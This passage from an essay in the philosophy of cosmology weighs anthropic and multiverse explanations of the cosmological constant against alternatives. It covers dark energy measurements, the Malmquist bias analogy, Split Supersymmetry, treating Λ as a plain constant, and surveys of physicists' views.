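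### Measurements of changing dark energy

Huang's model also predicts that, in universes with about as much matter as ours, w usually rises faster than it would if the field were rolling slowly. Huang compared this prediction with CMB data from Planck, distances from DESI's second data release, and a recent reanalysis of five years of supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey.

The fit uses a parameter, δ, which is zero if Λ is constant and negative if dark energy weakens the way a rolling field would. Huang finds δ = −0.050 ± 0.019, which is 2.7σ from zero. If Λ were constant, chance would produce a value at least this far from zero about one time in 140.

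This is evidence against a constant Λ, but it doesn't support anthropic selection, because the formula in the fit covers many models with a rolling field and most of them don't require other universes. Huang also compared four descriptions of dark energy. The scores in the last column of the table include a penalty for each extra parameter, and a more negative score is better.

| Description of dark energy | Extra parameters | Improvement in fit (χ²) | Score after the penalty |
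|---|---|---|---|
| Constant Λ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slowly rolling field | 1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Field that can speed up, as in Huang's model | 2 | 7.0 | −3 |
| w that changes steadily and can go below −1 | 2 | 12.2 | −8.2 |

A score of −3 is only weak evidence. In the best fit, w is −0.81 today and was lower in the past. It was below −1 when the universe was less than about 73 per cent of its present size. An ordinary axion cannot produce w below −1 while the total dark energy is positive, so if better data confirm that w was below −1, they will count against both axion models. Huang replies that such behaviour is hard to obtain from a well-motivated theory, which is a theoretical rather than observational reason to doubt the fit.

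Today's w seems to differ from −1 by roughly the amount that Murai and Takahashi expect from their model. But Huang points out that another recent analysis favours an axion mass close to the present expansion rate, well below the range that Murai and Takahashi consider typical when f is near the Planck scale.

Firm evidence that dark energy changes over time would count against any version of SpecPhys in which our region has a constant positive Λ and nothing else drives the acceleration. It would not show whether dark energy behaves differently in other regions. A result very close to w = −1 would make both axion models less probable but would not affect the probability of the usual string landscape. Neither result would be direct evidence for or against Multiverse, whereas a convincing detection of a bubble collision might be.

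Defenders can move easily between these models, which is itself a problem. Koberinski and colleagues think a line of research makes progress when it is both risky, meaning that new data could conflict with it, and constrained, meaning that researchers have only a few permitted ways to respond. Astronomers who used Newton's theory could respond to an unexpected motion by looking for an unseen planet, but they changed the law of gravity only as a last resort. Huang's model is risky because better measurements of the expansion could rule it out. The wider anthropic programme is much less constrained, since its defenders could respond by choosing another prior, another weighting or another source of dark energy.

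## Does the argument explain the value of a parameter?

Someone who asks why the cosmological constant, Λ, is so small may want to know why we *observe* a small value or why our universe *has* one. In the dial example, the need for observers explains why nobody sees a dial at 700, but not why the dial in our universe stopped at 50. To explain that, we would have to look at the process that set it.

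Carter thought that adding an ensemble of universes could turn a limit on a parameter into an explanation of its value. An ensemble does much more to explain what we observe than to explain what our universe is like.

### What the Malmquist bias explains

Koberinski and colleagues illustrate the limits of selection effects with the Malmquist bias in astronomy. A telescope detects only objects that look bright enough from Earth, so it can detect intrinsically bright objects from further away than faint ones. As a result, surveys overrepresent bright objects.

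Suppose one kind of star gives off 100 times as much light as another. Apparent brightness falls with the square of distance, so a telescope can detect the brighter kind ten times as far away, in a volume 1,000 times as large. Even if the fainter kind is 100 times as common, the telescope's survey will contain ten bright stars for every faint one.

The bias explains why bright stars dominate the survey although they are rare in space. It doesn't explain why any particular star is bright, which depends on properties such as its mass, or why faint stars are more common. Similarly, observers' need for galaxies may explain why nobody measures a vacuum density a million times greater than ρ₀, the present density of matter, but not how the vacuum density in our universe came to be 2.3ρ₀.

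The anthropic case also has a weakness that the Malmquist case lacks, because nobody can count the universes that have no observers. Astronomers can check the Malmquist bias by counting only nearby stars, where the telescope detects both kinds, and so recover the true proportions.

### The analogy with planets

Defenders often compare our universe to a planet. The Earth orbits in the Sun's habitable zone, the range of distances at which a planet can have liquid water. No law of physics requires this. In 1596 Johannes Kepler tried to derive the spacing of the planets from the five regular solids, but no such law exists. The modern explanation is that planets orbit at many distances from their stars, and beings like us could live only on a planet at a suitable distance.

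The number and variety of planets explain why some are temperate, and the selection effect explains why we live on one of them. The history of the gas and dust around the young Sun explains why the Earth orbits where it does.

An anthropic account of Λ could have the same parts. In Bousso and Polchinski's mechanism, a region gets its Λ through a series of quantum jumps that each change one flux. If our region formed in this way, those jumps would causally explain its Λ, although each happened by chance. Observers play no role in that history. The explanation of why our universe has its Λ would therefore come from SpecPhys, while the existence of observers would explain only why we don't find ourselves in a region with a very different value.

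In *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980–2000*, Dimopoulos (2026) compares suspicion of the multiverse to the old belief that there was only one solar system. It took centuries to recognise that there are about 10²² of them. He admits that the analogy is imperfect, because astronomers eventually observed other planetary systems directly, whereas any access to a multiverse is far more indirect. This difference matters, since we accept the explanation of the Earth's orbit partly because we know that other planets exist.

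### The lack of a rival explanation

Defenders also point out that nobody has a better explanation. Garriga and Vilenkin wrote that anthropic selection was the only explanation they knew for the puzzles about Λ. Before 1998, physicists could hope to explain why Λ is exactly zero, but a small positive value seemed "totally incomprehensible". *A Mini Review of some Dark Matter/BSM Physics and a Bit More* (2025) reports that decades of effort have not produced a generally accepted mechanism that keeps Λ small despite huge quantum corrections. The review *Dynamics of dark energy* suggests that if any problem needs an anthropic argument, it may be this one.

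According to *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014), proponents also feel vindicated because naive calculations of Λ are wrong by 120 orders of magnitude, and anthropic predictions by only a few. This comparison overstates the success of the anthropic approach, because most of the improvement comes from requiring that galaxies can form. That requirement gives Weinberg's upper limit, which is only about 240 times the measured value and doesn't depend on other universes.

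### From Λ to the hierarchy problem

Dimopoulos, who has spent much of his career on physics beyond the standard model (BSM), describes how the case of Λ changed his mind. When Weinberg told him about the anthropic argument in October 1987, Dimopoulos left thinking that "the great man had lost his marbles". In 1998, astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The implied Λ was well below Weinberg's limit, but in a range to which Martel and colleagues had given an appreciable probability. Dimopoulos calls this "a striking success of anthropic reasoning". He adds that it doesn't prove there is a multiverse, and that it depends on which quantities vary and how one weights the vacua.

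He thinks this success and the many vacua of string theory together give a compelling reason to try anthropic approaches to the *hierarchy problem*, the question of why gravity is so weak. The energy scale of the weak nuclear force is 17 orders of magnitude below the Planck scale, where gravity becomes strong. If very heavy particles exist, their quantum effects tend to greatly increase the mass of the Higgs particle, and with it the weak scale. Without a mechanism that prevents this, the contributions may have to cancel to about one part in 10³⁴.

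For decades, physicists looked for such a mechanism. A leading candidate was supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a partner, but experiments have not found them. In 1998 Agrawal, Barr, Donoghue and Seckel proposed an anthropic alternative. They argued that the weak scale has to be roughly at its observed value for both light and heavy atomic nuclei to exist. Dimopoulos and Nima Arkani-Hamed combined this idea with supersymmetry in 2004. In their theory, now called Split Supersymmetry, some partners are very heavy and others fairly light. The theory leaves the weak scale to anthropic selection but keeps two advantages of ordinary supersymmetry. The strengths of three forces still converge at high energy, and one of the partners could be the dark matter.

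Exploring this idea was reasonable, but the success with Λ supports it less than Dimopoulos suggests. More recent calculations with a flat prior put the probability of a Λ no larger than ours between 0.5 and 13 per cent. Even a clear success with Λ would not show that the weak scale also varies between universes, which is a separate premise of the new explanation.

### Why the premises need independent support

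A burst pipe explains a wet floor only if a pipe has burst. Similarly, Koberinski and colleagues hold that the strong anthropic argument could explain the observed parameters if we had independent reasons to accept its premises about the multiverse. Without such reasons, they count it as at most a "possible candidate explanation", which depends on the future success of some speculative theory.

A defender could reply that scientists often accept a hypothesis because it explains the facts, as a plumber infers a burst pipe from a wet floor. But the plumber already knows that the house has pipes and that pipes sometimes burst, and we don't have comparable knowledge about universes.

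*What's the trouble with anthropic reasoning?* adds that, without a fundamental reason to prefer one way of weighting universes, the anthropic principle cannot explain the value of Λ. Barnes and colleagues' simulations support this, because changing only the weighting made our Λ look either unusual or ordinary. Without a weighting, someone who accepts all three premises can explain why we observe a Λ below some limit, but not why we observe this particular value.

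Sidan A and colleagues are also wary of more detailed explanations. They find anthropic selection convincing only when it relies on purely qualitative arguments about gravity, such as Weinberg's requirement that at least one galaxy can form. By that standard, the argument from atomic nuclei to the weak scale would be unconvincing.

### Λ as a plain constant

Perhaps Λ needs no explanation. Bianchi and Rovelli (2010), in *Why all these prejudices against a constant?*, argue that it is simply a constant of nature whose value we have measured. The most general form of Einstein's equations contains two constants, G and Λ, and there is no physical reason to leave one out. They would find a Λ of exactly zero more puzzling than a small one.

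People often object that Einstein called the constant his greatest blunder. He wanted a universe that neither expands nor contracts, so he gave Λ exactly the value needed to balance the attraction of matter. Bianchi and Rovelli think his mistake was failing to notice that this balance is unstable, and so missing the chance to predict the expansion of the universe.

Bianchi and Rovelli also reply to the coincidence problem, arguing that the period in which matter and dark energy have similar densities looks short only on a logarithmic scale. They compare dark energy with ordinary matter, whose density is now about 30 times lower. With that ratio, the two densities stay within a factor of 100 of each other from when the universe is 7 per cent of its present size until it is about 1.5 times its present size, which on a linear scale includes most of the expansion so far.

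They add that we shouldn't expect to live at a random time anyway, just as we shouldn't expect to live at a random place on a planet that is mostly ocean. They accept this "very mild form of anthropic principle", although they describe themselves as furious opponents of anthropic arguments in theoretical physics. Their point is essentially Dicke's argument about the age of the universe.

The most serious objection comes from calculating the energy of empty space. Even if physicists include only energies up to about 100 GeV, a range that experiments have explored, the result is 55 orders of magnitude too large. Bianchi and Rovelli agree that this is a real problem, but they consider it a problem for particle physics. General relativity with a small Λ describes the acceleration well, so if a derivation of Λ from quantum fields gives an absurd answer, they would question the derivation before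 the constant.

They also cite evidence that *changes* in vacuum energy have weight. Quantum fluctuations slightly alter the electrical energy of atomic nuclei, by different amounts in aluminium and platinum. Experiments show that the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass is the same for both metals to one part in 10¹², so this energy must gravitate like any other. But the corresponding fluctuations in empty space do not seem to contribute to Λ, and nobody knows why.

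Treating Λ as a plain constant therefore leaves a difficult problem unsolved, because something must stop the vacuum from producing an enormous Λ without also forcing Λ to be zero. The view is still simpler than the anthropic one. Koberinski and colleagues point out that, on both views, Λ could have had a different value in our universe. They prefer the plain constant because the anthropic view adds unconfirmed physics.

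A defender can answer that an ensemble makes it likely that a habitable value occurs somewhere, whereas without one our universe was just lucky. But we can call it lucky only if a habitable Λ was improbable, and Koberinski and colleagues deny that we can know this without a theory of how Λ gets its value. They write that probabilities are "something we achieve after study". They also observe that the fine-structure constant, about 1/137, is far from 1, so we have no general reason to expect the numbers in physics to be close to 1. If there is no justified probability for Λ, its small value may not need an ensemble to explain it.

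The plain constant also makes a firmer prediction, that dark energy never changes and w is always exactly −1. If dark energy does change, defenders of anthropic selection could switch to an axion model.

### Does the argument close off inquiry?

If Λ varies by chance from one region to another, there is no deeper law from which to derive its value. Koberinski and colleagues object that accepting this explanation would end the search for such a law. They make the same objection to treating Λ as a plain constant, though they allow that either view could be true. Astronomers have rightly stopped looking for a law that fixes the number of planets in the solar system, but Koberinski and colleagues think it is premature to stop looking for one that fixes Λ on the basis of an unconfirmed theory.

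*What Naturalness Measures* (2026) finds support for this worry in the history of particle physics. Physicists responded to the problem of the Higgs's small mass with new theories, such as supersymmetry, because they had reasons to expect new particles at energies they could reach. They had no such reasons for Λ, and turned to anthropic selection instead. On this account, the failure to explain Λ led to "a change in what counts as explanation". The contrast is less sharp after 2004, when Dimopoulos and Arkani-Hamed applied anthropic selection to the Higgs too.

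In practice, anthropic ideas have also led to new research. Split Supersymmetry predicts that one of the new particles, the gluino, may live long enough to leave unusual tracks in a detector, and physicists at the Large Hadron Collider are looking for them. Others are searching for the many light axions that string theory seems to predict. *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape* describes how dark energy should change over time. (Dimopoulos accepts that neither a gluino of this kind nor several axions would by themselves establish a multiverse.)

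This research only partly answers the objection, because it mostly tests the theories that accompany anthropic selection and does not test the claim that Λ has no deeper explanation. A better answer is that anthropic selection leaves more to explain. Astronomers who gave up on deriving the Earth's distance from the Sun could still ask how planetary systems form and which distances are common. Similarly, physicists can try to derive the prior distribution for Λ from a theory of how universes arise. The objection is fair against anyone who treats anthropic selection as a reason to stop looking for explanations, but the argument doesn't require that.

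The wait for experimental tests may be a greater obstacle than philosophical objections. Dimopoulos expects that the colliders with the best chance of testing Split Supersymmetry may be half a century away, and says this delay has a "paralyzing effect" on any theory whose decisive tests need such high energies.

### Removing surprise

Azhar and Linnemann take a position between the two sides. They think anthropic reasoning, including their own version without observers, "explains away our surprise" about a parameter's value, a phrase they adapt from Earman. They do not think it explains the value in the way that physical theories usually explain things.

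Their reason is that an anthropic argument runs in the opposite direction from a normal explanation. The value of Λ helps to explain why galaxies formed billions of years later, but an anthropic argument starts with the later conditions and works back to Λ. In the same way, we can calculate the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Azhar and Linnemann add that Λ may have an ordinary causal explanation that we don't know about, and that anthropic reasoning should not replace it.

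This seems to me the best description of what the selection effect does, but how much surprise it removes depends on what surprised us. The need for observers is enough to explain why we don't see a universe without galaxies. As Baxter points out, it does not explain why a universe with life exists. Someone who believes in only one universe may still be surprised that it is habitable, like the survivor in van Inwagen's lottery who drew the one safe straw. A large and varied ensemble of universes would remove that surprise too. We would also need a probability distribution to remove any surprise that the vacuum density is 2.3ρ₀ instead of, say, 50ρ₀.

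### The role of Weinberg's bound

Koberinski and colleagues instead treat Weinberg's calculation as a test of the assumptions used to predict Λ, which requires neither explaining Λ nor assuming other universes. In 1987, they write, there was little direct evidence about the size of Λ, but excellent evidence for both general relativity and the standard model of particle physics. If both theories are correct, and the energy of empty space acts as a cosmological constant, Λ should be enormous. Weinberg showed that galaxies could not form if Λ were that large. Since galaxies exist, at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

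Even the cautious calculation, which stops at 100 GeV, gives a Λ more than 50 orders of magnitude above Weinberg's limit.

Koberinski and colleagues may underestimate what astronomers already knew. Such a large Λ would normally also make the universe expand extremely fast, and astronomers had measured the expansion rate long before 1987. So there was probably other evidence of a conflict besides Weinberg's bound, though his bound didn't depend on measuring the expansion.

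On their account, the bound gave physicists a reason to look for a mechanism that makes Λ small. Once astronomers had measured Λ, physicists no longer needed the bound for this, because they could compare the calculated value directly with the measured one. Dimopoulos instead remembers that the bound, together with the 1998 discovery, persuaded him and others that there might be no such mechanism. These accounts are compatible. The bound showed that the calculated Λ was wrong, whether or not other universes exist, and some physicists later combined it with an ensemble of universes to explain why Λ is small.

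### How opinion divides

Two recent surveys asked physicists what explains the values of the constants of nature. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025) reports a survey at a conference in August 2024. Of 151 registered participants, 85 returned the survey, and 79 gave a single answer to this question. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports answers to a similar question from readers of *Physics Magazine* and members of the American Physical Society. That survey ran online from July to September 2025 and had 1,675 respondents.

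| What explains the constants? | Copenhagen | Big Mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| They are brute facts | 33% | 26.0% |
| Anthropic selection in a multiverse | 24% | 19.9% |
| Necessity (Copenhagen) or a principle (Big Mysteries) | 9% | 15.7% |
| A Darwinian process, such as universes born inside black holes | 10% | 6.2% |
| An intelligent designer | 3% | 8.9% |
| Other | 9% | 10.6% |
| No opinion | 13% | 12.6% |

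The most common answer in both surveys was that the constants are brute facts, which is close to Bianchi and Rovelli's view of Λ. In the PhilPapers survey, 32 per cent of philosophers also chose brute facts, and anthropic selection came fourth. Afshordi and colleagues conclude that many physicists don't feel forced to choose between a multiverse and a designer, since only 28.8 per cent chose one of those two answers.

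Neither survey used a random sample of physicists. In Copenhagen, brute facts got 26 votes and anthropic selection got 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The larger survey has less random error, but anyone who saw it online could choose whether to take part.

People who believe in one kind of multiverse also tend to believe in another. In the larger survey, 87 people chose both anthropic selection and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If the two answers were unrelated, we would expect about 36.

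We can infer little about Λ in particular from the results, because both questions were about the constants in general. The organisers also didn't ask separately why our universe has its constants and why we observe them. A physicist could consistently answer that the constants are brute facts in each universe and that anthropic selection explains which of them we see.
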